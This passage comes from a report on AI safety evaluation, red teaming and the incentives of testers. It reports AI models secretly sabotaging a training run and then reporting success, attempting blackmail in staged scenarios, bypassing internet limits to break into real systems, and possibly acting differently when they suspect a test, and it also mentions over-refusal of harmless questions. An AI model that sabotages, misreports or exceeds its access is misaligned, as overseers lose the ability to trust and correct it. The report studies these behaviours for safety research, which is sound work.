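The testers would worry more about the first model, although the second is ten times as likely to misbehave with a real user. They could discard the runs in which a model's suspicion of a test appears in its output, but this works only if such suspicion always appears there.

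In their 2026 study, Lynch and colleagues counted how often this happened. In one scenario, an AI agent works on a fictional research project that will remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent has objected and lost the argument. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load any file left in a certain folder without checking it, so it put in a file full of zeros. The training ran normally but changed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project's leader asked direct questions.

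The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Only two models secretly sabotaged the work: Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. However, most of the models sometimes interfered without permission and told the team about it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, far more often than most of the other models. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%), a difference much too small to mean anything with so few runs. Lynch and colleagues find it striking that the only model that regularly sabotaged the work in secret also suspected a test most often, but they can't tell whether one caused the other. They chose a main example in which Gemini never mentions a test, but warn that it could still have recognized one.

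Summerfield and colleagues also urge caution about claims of "evaluation awareness". In one study, the term referred to the finding that models are good at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. Sorting transcripts is a different skill from noticing a test while taking one, and neither skill proves that a model changes its behavior when it recognizes a test.

The 2026 study was a striking demonstration that also provided some measurement. Lynch and colleagues published their transcripts, gave margins of error, and admitted that they had looked for dramatic failures. They wrote many scenarios, adjusted them against a few models (especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), and kept the ones that worked. The rates therefore can't be used to rank the models, because another model might have failed just as often in a scenario adjusted to suit it. With only 20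 runs, Gemini's true rate of secret sabotage in this scenario could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 14%.

Publishing a scenario makes it less useful as a test, because later models may learn about it in training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used the blackmail and espionage scenarios to test whether a new way of prompting models made them behave better. The models clearly refused to steal the files. In the blackmail scenario, they refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. With so little bad behavior to reduce, the researchers couldn't tell whether their method helped, and concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. People looking for flaws can keep their best scenarios private for this reason, but an organization that wants to convince the public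 has to make some of its scenarios public.

### Repairing the test result or the model

Anthropic's researchers traced much of the blackmail to a gap in the company's safety training. Nearly all of the examples of good behavior used to train the Claude 4 models were ordinary chats, and few or none showed a model using tools such as an email account. The models had therefore learned to refuse a rude request from a user, but not how to act when they came across an executive's secrets.

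Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. They started with the obvious one, which was to write thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and train the model on examples of an AI behaving well in them. They measured the results on three staged scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

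| Extra training | Amount | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of the reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of those explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row, the human faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training looks very little like the tests. This training worked as well as the largest set of near copies, though it used only about a twenty-eighth as much material.

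The models differed more in a separate automated audit, which Kutasov and colleagues used to look for other kinds of misbehavior. Training on near copies of the staged scenarios did not improve the audit results, and the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. The researchers conclude that training on near copies is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making the model much safer.

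Anthropic had already released models with this weakness. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of the scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic did not train that way. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, but its result agrees with theirs.

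Famous tests create this temptation because a company whose model is widely known to blackmail people has a strong reason to lower its blackmail rate, and outsiders can easily understand a score of zero. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on blackmail. But Haiku 4.5 was one of the models trained on near copies of the test, so its score is weak evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic could distinguish a better score from better behavior only because it had kept a separate audit that nobody was training against.

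There is still a good case that the blackmail scenario was useful. It led Anthropic to look for a cause, and the search produced training methods that seem to help in situations the testers hadn't planned for. We don't know how much harm this prevented, since nobody has counted real cases of blackmail by these models. We also don't know whether the publicity was necessary. Kutasov and colleagues say it was clear after Claude 4 that the safety training needed work, and Anthropic's private assessments might have been enough. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe it has solved the problem. However, Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations.

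### A model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Only selected organizations received the model, to help them secure their software. A company that calls its product too dangerous for general release is also advertising the product's power, and outsiders who can't use it have trouble checking the claim.

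The AI Security Institute (AISI) provided some evidence from outside the company. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. This supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. But the network had weak defenses and a route that AISI had planted for attackers to find, so the result couldn't show how the model would do against a well-run company.

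### Twelve runs out of twelve

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Security experts reviewed its design, and nobody planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, which had no human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
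|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 out of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 out of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all 12 runs is much more informative than a single success would have been. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had under a 5% chance of succeeding every time. However, all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy but are weaker evidence of how many real companies it could break into.

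The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed several facts that made the result less dramatic. A setup error had given the models more access to the network's internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. No security staff were watching for intruders, so the test couldn't show whether a model would avoid getting caught. The network had no real users or cloud systems. AISI had also tested the models without OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, which it stated even in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

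Public coverage left out some of this. Constantin (2026) put the time of the fastest run in the headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median. Thesis9 notes that some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months that people had spent on the network. AISI spent those five months designing, building and securing the network, so they don't show how long a human attacker would need to break in.

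Under this report's definitions, the exercise was a measurement. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, so it wasn't staging a result it already believed. The result also had a persuasive use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the network, told organizations to reassess their defenses immediately. Organizers can therefore impress an audience without hiding a test's weak points if they publish the repeated runs and the mistakes along with the headline result.

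The test's effect on OpenAI is harder to determine. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI said it then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted fuller access to its hacking abilities. OpenAI published its top-level "Critical" rating for the model's hacking ability on November 17, two weeks before AISI announced its results. The announcement therefore can't have caused the rating, though AISI may have shared its findings privately before then. AISI changed its own test because of the setup error, and the next version will measure separately how well models break in from outside and how far they get once inside.

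## What researchers and testers say their field rewards

Test reports rarely explain why testers chose one project over another. Some people in the field have offered explanations, mostly in essays and forum posts and sometimes in research interviews. They are well placed to notice which projects win money and praise, and if people with different interests describe the same reward, it probably exists. But each of them sees only a small part of the field, so their accounts are better evidence of what it rewards than of whether its overall effort has shifted over the years. Several also have a stake in the question because they want the money spent on other work.

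### Problems that leaders can understand

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that fixing some safety problems can make a catastrophe more likely. The argument has four steps:

1. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. Other serious problems are illegible to them, because the problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well release a system that still has these.
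3. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so it brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent human extinction and may even make it more likely. Dai also argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Researchers and funders, Dai adds, probably overlook the same problems that leaders do, so few people work on them.

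Suppose a company won't release a model until the model stops helping people make biological weapons, and fixing that will take three years. Fixing a second flaw, which the company's leaders don't understand, will also take three years. If extra researchers finish the first fix in 18 months, the company will release the model with the second flaw half fixed. But if the company was going to release the model in 18 months anyway, the extra researchers will simply have made it safer.

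Dai's argument partly supports demonstrations. It counts against repairing flaws everyone already worries about, and in favor of showing leaders a danger they have missed. But some dangers may be hard to show to anyone. Dai at first gave no example of an illegible problem, explaining that most readers would misunderstand or dismiss it. A follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, suggests that it may work better to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see.

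### Would leaders wait?

Many replies to Dai disputed the first step. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

Dai answered that the argument still works for any problem that would hold up a release. That keeps the argument valid but narrows its conclusion, because if few problems hold up releases, there is little reason to avoid most legible work. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability suggests that at least some problems do.

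Another commenter discussed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which had prompted Dai's post. His job would include improving the document that describes how the company's models should behave. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre document, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The commenter also argued that problems become easier to solve once they are legible, because researchers can then test solutions by experiment, so a researcher who moves on at that point may leave just when the work is most useful.

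One reader suggested that many safety researchers already agree with Dai's logic and believe they are working on problems that executives and officials don't yet understand. If so, they would disagree with Dai about what executives know, which someone could find out by asking the executives.

A commenter who had given up income to work on neglected problems pointed out that if nobody else understands a problem, funders can't easily tell a researcher who is making progress from one who is wasting time. Funders who prefer work they can understand may miss important problems, but they also protect themselves from bad research.

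### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth accuses most AI safety researchers of behaving like a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his story, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice picks a hard problem, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another kind of work. Bob picks an easier problem and produces small but tangible results, so he keeps getting paid by funders who can see that he is making progress but not whether it matters.

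In the multitask model, a bonus leads people to switch tasks. Wentworth's explanation requires only that people quit hard problems at a higher rate than easy ones. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of the first group and 20% of the second leave. After three years, about 3 people will still be working on hard problems and 26 on easy ones, even though nobody has switched.

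Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI will favor a safety adviser whose theory seems to permit racing. He also thinks newcomers flinch from a hard problem when they see no way to start, then find a reason to work on something easier.

However, he assumes that most researchers are doing this and doesn't try to prove it. He apologizes for being unfair to the people he describes, and accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Bob's tangible results also don't have to be demonstrations.

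### What funders can point to

In an online discussion of why funders seem so keen on AI evaluations, one participant guessed that an evaluation gives them something concrete to show for their money, while theoretical research may produce nothing tangible and a campaign for a new law may fail. The participant added that AI companies also like evaluations, so a funder can expect them to use the result and can stay on good terms with them. The participant presented this as speculation about funders' psychology. Comparing the applications funders accept and reject would be better evidence.

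*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a 2026 essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, is harsher. It argues that testing dangerous models helps only if a law stops companies from releasing them, and that evaluations have drawn money and attention away from getting such laws passed. The adviser recommends ControlAI as a better use of the money. A commenter replied that the European Union, California and other places already have laws on AI, and that evaluators' work often helped get them passed. Another thought laws would be easier to pass if organizations able to do the required testing already existed.

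According to the essay, anonymous insiders say they can't publicly oppose AI companies without losing access to the models. The essay also quotes the chief executive of METR, a leading evaluation group, who said that none of the group's work so far had provided "meaningful oversight". Some of that work was under confidentiality agreements, and METR had no formal authorization to alert anyone if it found something worrying. The chief executive's testimony is stronger than the insiders' because it comes from a named person and doesn't flatter METR.

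Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators more access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they committed to embedding evaluators in their companies, with privileges like those of employees. It also describes tensions over what the evaluators may publish. If companies can block publication, evaluators will have less reason to look for findings that companies would want to hide.

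### What persuades people

In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects demonstrations, new models and small accidents to prompt much more action than evaluations do. He thinks evaluations are hard to do well, and worries that people overlook this because evaluations are easier to start than most research. He wants each evaluation to measure something rigorously, track improvement over a wide range of ability, concern a widely recognized danger, and lead to a useful response. He often sees proposals that meet none of these criteria.

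Ngo also advises evaluators to aim either for insight or for persuasion, because trying for both is likely to achieve neither. A persuasive test must be simple enough for onlookers to see that nobody rigged it, while a test designed for insight may need to be more complicated. The hacking test on AISI's Zero Energy network is a partial counterexample, since it was a careful measurement that also alarmed officials. Ngo still favored funding talented people to work on evaluations.

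ControlAI's experience gives his view some support. When the group uses technical results in its campaigns, it now tends to choose Anthropic's blackmail scenario or a report on models resisting shutdown, rather than the work of evaluation groups. But its adviser considers a short statement on extinction risk by leading experts more useful than any of these. The campaigner Holly Elmore likewise argued, in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, that no scientific result can replace advocacy. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations help experts understand the situation as well as persuade lawmakers.

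### A working example or nothing

Many computer security specialists dismiss a claimed flaw unless someone can show them a working attack. This practice rewards demonstrations, with good reason, because it separates people who have found real flaws from people who want to sound clever.

AI safety researchers have debated online whether to adopt the rule. A supporter cited Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors. Its discoverers showed that they could use it to read passwords from another program, and the supporter believed the chipmaker Intel took the flaw seriously only because of that demonstration. Specialists worried less about Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips, because the working attacks were slow and difficult. The demonstrations helped people judge how serious each flaw was, as well as whether it existed.

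Opponents replied that security specialists don't always wait for a demonstration. Firefox's developers treat some crashes as security flaws without a working attack, because many similar crashes have turned out to be exploitable. Cryptographers held a conference on defending against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored the number 15. AI researchers have a shorter record of past failures to rely on, so examples are more valuable, but ignoring every risk that lacks an example is also more dangerous.

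Without the rule, people who raise alarms can earn credit too easily, because others remember the predicted attacks that happen and soon forget the rest. Someone who lists every possible danger will therefore look wise when a few occur.

### Selling the cure

Security companies can also use demonstrations to sell products. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff describes how a company might win a customer. The company runs an automated attack program against the customer's chatbot, shows the alarmed head of security a list of terrible answers, and offers a filter that supposedly blocks nearly all such attacks. Schulhoff says the program always finds something because every current language model is vulnerable. The filter looks effective because it is judged by the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading.

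He calls this account partly speculative and doesn't say how many sales happen this way. His criticism of the filters has better support, because he was one of the researchers on that study. One of his other arguments is weak. He points out that a filter that stops 99% of attacks would still leave an astronomical number of possible prompts, but a customer needs to know how quickly a real attacker would find one that works.

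Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, which holds AI hacking contests and sells red-teaming engagements to companies, and he also sells courses and a certificate in AI red teaming. When he advises companies to hire or train an expert, he is recommending something he sells. But he also tells them that most of their chatbots don't need protection from these attacks, which is against his financial interest. He recommends testing the connections between a model and other software, where a successful attack could leak data or send emails.

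### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or closely related work in China, including company staff, contractors and university researchers. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. Ren and colleagues found them through social networks and referrals, so they may not be typical even of Chinese testers.

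Several testers described employers who didn't want serious flaws found. Testing usually began after developers had built the product, when repairs were expensive. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defending team should win. Another worked on weather software and produced fake disaster reports with entertaining touches, which managers thought could promote the product on social media. But when the testers got into the underlying system and paused its weather sensors, the managers were furious and ordered them to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

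In that case the employer welcomed a good demonstration but punished the discovery of a flaw, which is close to what critics of demonstrations fear. Other interviews fit Michael Power's prediction about paperwork better. A tester of a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand banned terms. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant with safety rules, because regulators would go after the worst offender.

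The testers also had little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. This suggests that some employers value testing less than building and defending products, but it doesn't show that they value demonstrations more than finding bugs. The questions Ren and colleagues describe didn't cover pay or promotion.

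*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a larger American study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It covers how to run red teaming, who should take part and whose interests it protects, so its focus is the purpose of red teaming rather than careers in the field.

### What gets published

Academic testers also need to publish. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three researchers who worked on language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top-ranked models. Researchers in other fields reported no such pressure. Three people are too few to represent a field, but their account suggests that measurement on familiar scales, as well as striking demonstrations, can help researchers publish.

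Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that reviewers make it easier to publish an attack than a defense. An attack can succeed once, against one version of one model, while a defense has to withstand every attack that reviewers can think of. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research:

| Where the papers appeared | Attacks | Defenses | Attacks per defense |
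|---|---|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 189 | 90 | 2.1 |
| AI conferences and journals | 332 | 297 | 1.1 |
| All sources | 644 | 518 | 1.2 |

The bias isn't universal, since three of the leading AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had slightly more defense papers than attack papers. The counts depend on which subjects the reviews covered, and companies often keep their defenses private. An attack paper may also report a previously unknown flaw, which makes it bug-finding. Zhang's figures therefore suggest that researchers get more credit for finding flaws than for fixing them, but they don't show whether demonstrations have an advantage over other ways of finding flaws.

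*Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities, comes closer to measuring drift. It sorted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers had moved from understanding models toward attacking and constraining them. Of these papers, 422 were about red teaming, while only 0.4% audited a system. This is a change in what researchers publish, but the red teaming category includes both searches for unknown flaws and new demonstrations of known ones.

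## What published AI evaluations show about practice

We can check some of what testers say about their field against the evaluations that they and developers publish. These evaluations show what testers looked for, what they disclosed and sometimes what a developer did next. They are weaker evidence of how testers spend their time, because companies and governments keep much of their testing private.

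### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, tried to work out what companies and researchers were doing when they said they were red teaming. They searched news stories and published reports and found six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. They also sorted 104 research papers and read public comments that NIST, the US standards agency, had collected on the subject.

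The exercises differed widely in aim and length. One concerned risks to national security, while others had a broad aim such as uncovering harmful behavior. Two lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers and contest entrants had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, which quickly yields bad answers but does little to uncover new flaws.

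| Result | Exercises, out of six |
|---|---|
| Found harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed | 6 |
| Published specific examples of harmful behavior | 3 |
| Published the full set of attacks (38,961 of them) | 1 |
| Published the complete cost | 0 |
| Led to a decision not to release the model | 0 |

The top row is good evidence that red teaming finds flaws. But nobody can calculate the yield without knowing the costs, and the developers often described their repairs in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the flaws were gone.

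The zero in the last row is weak evidence that these exercises rarely stop a release. Feffer and colleagues found the exercises through public reports, and companies have little reason to publish reports on testing models they abandon. The sample also has only six exercises. Even if three in ten exercises stopped a release, there would be a 12% chance of finding none in a sample that size. However, Feffer and colleagues also give reasons to expect few stopped releases. A company's own testers have a conflict of interest that may keep them from ever recommending that a release be stopped, and outside testers usually have no power to enforce such a recommendation.

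### What verges on security theater

The paper's full title includes the question of whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater"; the second phrase is Schneier's term. Feffer and colleagues think companies may well be using red teaming effectively in private. They say it "verges on security theater" to offer red teaming, as loosely as people define it in public, as the answer to every regulatory concern about a model.

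They therefore object to what people claim the tests show. A company could run an excellent search for flaws and still mislead a regulator by implying that the search covered everything.

Feffer and colleagues also conclude that public talk about red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution. They note that a presidential order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying who should take part, which flaws to look for or how to report them. This vagueness makes it hard for an official to tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one. It is weaker evidence of anyone's motives, since people often use vague terms for new activities.

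The research papers had a different problem, according to the survey. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaking private information, while 14 covered both and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think this gives disputed harms too much attention, and add that efforts to prevent them have made some models refuse harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of coke. But their disputed category includes instructions for building a bomb, which could do far more damage than many leaks, so a count of papers doesn't show how much harm each line of work could prevent.

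Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect everything around it. They propose that red teams question a product at seven stages, from whether it needs AI at all to how the company retires it. A team that receives only the finished model gets involved too late for much of this. They argue mainly from the history of red teaming in armies and computer security, and don't measure how much more their approach would find.

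### 179 warnings and 25 answers

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three coauthors looked for public evidence that AI companies had acted on outside evaluators' findings. They reviewed reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

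| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports | 449 |
| Separate findings in them | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could mean a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

A response counted only if the company described a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and credited the finding for it. The other 154 findings (86%) had no such response.

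Companies may have fixed some of the flaws behind the 86% of warnings with no announced repair. A developer might not announce a repair, perhaps because doing so would help attackers find the flaw in older versions. It may also have found the flaw before the outsiders did and see no reason to credit them. But some of the 25 announced repairs may not have worked. Repeating the original tests on current models and counting the flaws that remain could give a better estimate.

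Casper and his coauthors found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings but took binding action in only one case. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs, like those in food, medicine and finance. The American live-fire law did something similar for weapons.

The same records could help settle whether demonstrations are useful. If flaws that made the news were fixed more often than equally serious flaws that didn't, that would strongly favor publicity. If the rates were the same, publicity probably added little.

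The format of evaluators' reports also affects what outsiders can count. OpenAI advises evaluators to state the claim they tested and their evidence that the result is valid. It says these claims usually concern what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds up, or how models compare. Testing any of these means measuring something defined in advance. A search for unknown flaws starts without a claim, so it would fit awkwardly into such a report. OpenAI also describes testing that could reveal such flaws, including red teaming meant to stress its safeguards and separate sessions in which specialists try a model directly and fill in surveys about its abilities. But if most evaluators adopted the recommended format, published reports would contain less evidence of searches for unknown flaws, even if evaluators did as much searching as before.

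### A risk report and its reviewers

Some developers now publish an argument that their models are safe enough, as well as their test results. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, concerns misalignment, which means that a model has aims or habits its developers don't want. The argument has three main parts:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely.
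- If a model did try to do something catastrophic, monitoring and other safeguards would have a reasonable chance of preventing it.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

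METR accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. This matters because an argument that relies on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable model. If the methods can't detect a higher risk, Anthropic may not notice when the argument stops working.

A document that argues for a conclusion its authors already hold can resemble the Nimrod's safety case. Anthropic's report differs in at least one way, because it contains a good deal of bad news. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz picks out admissions that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, had let unrestricted agents reach sensitive resources without monitoring them, and had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Anthropic didn't have to reveal these mistakes,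 and a report meant only to reassure people would have left them out, although Anthropic still chose which mistakes to disclose.

METR had criticized Anthropic's risk reports before. In March, METR (2026) warned that alignment tests may be less informative when a model detects that it is being tested. In May, METR (2026) found that a report on AI doing AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Each time, METR also reviewed planned changes that it expected Anthropic to publish. Outside review can therefore get a developer to correct its documents. Outsiders can less easily tell whether it also changes how the developer trains or monitors its models.

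### More access, less to publish

*FLARE-AI* (2026) sorts evaluators into the developer's own staff, those who work for it under contract, and those who are fully independent. Contracted evaluators have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors had under the old rules. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays for it, and how people interpret the results. When Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in the fall of 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, noted questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

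Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release, through the kind of interface customers use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators in the company instead, with access to its staff, documents and internal systems. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news article that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

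Two METR documents from November show what this access led to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) uses the same access to judge the danger. We can compare them with the October review of misalignment, which METR had agreed to do before the new arrangement:

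| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact information that wasn't public |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for its assessment |
| METR's conclusion | Risk from misalignment was low | Risk from automated research was low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

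METR knew much more in November, but readers could check less of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since the assessment was about how to do AI research faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures are a useful safeguard because readers at least know what is missing.

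In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about safety are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outside evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra works with METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. A September 2026 article from the Washington think tank Brookings makes a related point in its title, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*.

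Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties would probably have to stay away from the audit.

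METR's reviews are some evidence that it doesn't mainly try to please Anthropic, since it called the company's risk report far from adequate. But METR also agreed in October and November that the danger was low, so we haven't seen what would happen if it told Anthropic to stop a release. Gujarat's reform succeeded with back-checks and a regulator that could punish the worst polluters, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic has no obvious equivalent of either.

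### Hacking tests that reached the internet

In the summer of 2026, several AI models attacked real computer systems while their developers or outside testers were measuring their abilities. OpenAI's models bypassed limits on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins at the end of July and later found a fourth. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Jake Taylor, 2026) describes a similar case at Meta. AISI's incident with the open-source project happened in the same period.

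The tests were meant to measure how well a model could hack. Nobody had planned to find out whether it would attack a stranger's computer, so in that sense the discoveries were accidental. But in at least two of the cases, ordinary checks revealed what had happened. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and Anthropic searched its records.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such incidents. It first used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.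 A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is useful evidence about reading logs, which the measured comparisons of testing methods didn't cover. A small sample would probably have missed all three incidents. If each took up one transcript, someone who read 1,000 of the original 141,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. The automated search was much more thorough, but an incident had still gone unnoticed for about seven months.

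Anthropic attributed the break-ins partly to a setup mistake. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access when it was connected. In a letter to Congress, the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The quotation comes from a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which notes that Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

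Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) explains the break-ins more fully, attributing them to poor operational security and to Claude's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's testers had already found both of Claude's tendencies, and the company had described them in earlier system cards. It hadn't fixed them well enough to prevent the break-ins, so the failure was at least as much in fixing known flaws as in finding unknown ones.

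The incidents may partly reflect drift, with companies so keen to measure impressive hacking skills that they neglected the security of their own tests. The published accounts don't prove this, because they don't compare the time staff spent on security with the time they spent on demonstrations, in 2026 or in any earlier year. The tests that went wrong were also measurements, so if they did displace a search for flaws, demonstrations weren't the cause. The old precautions may have failed simply because the models became good enough at hacking to get past them.

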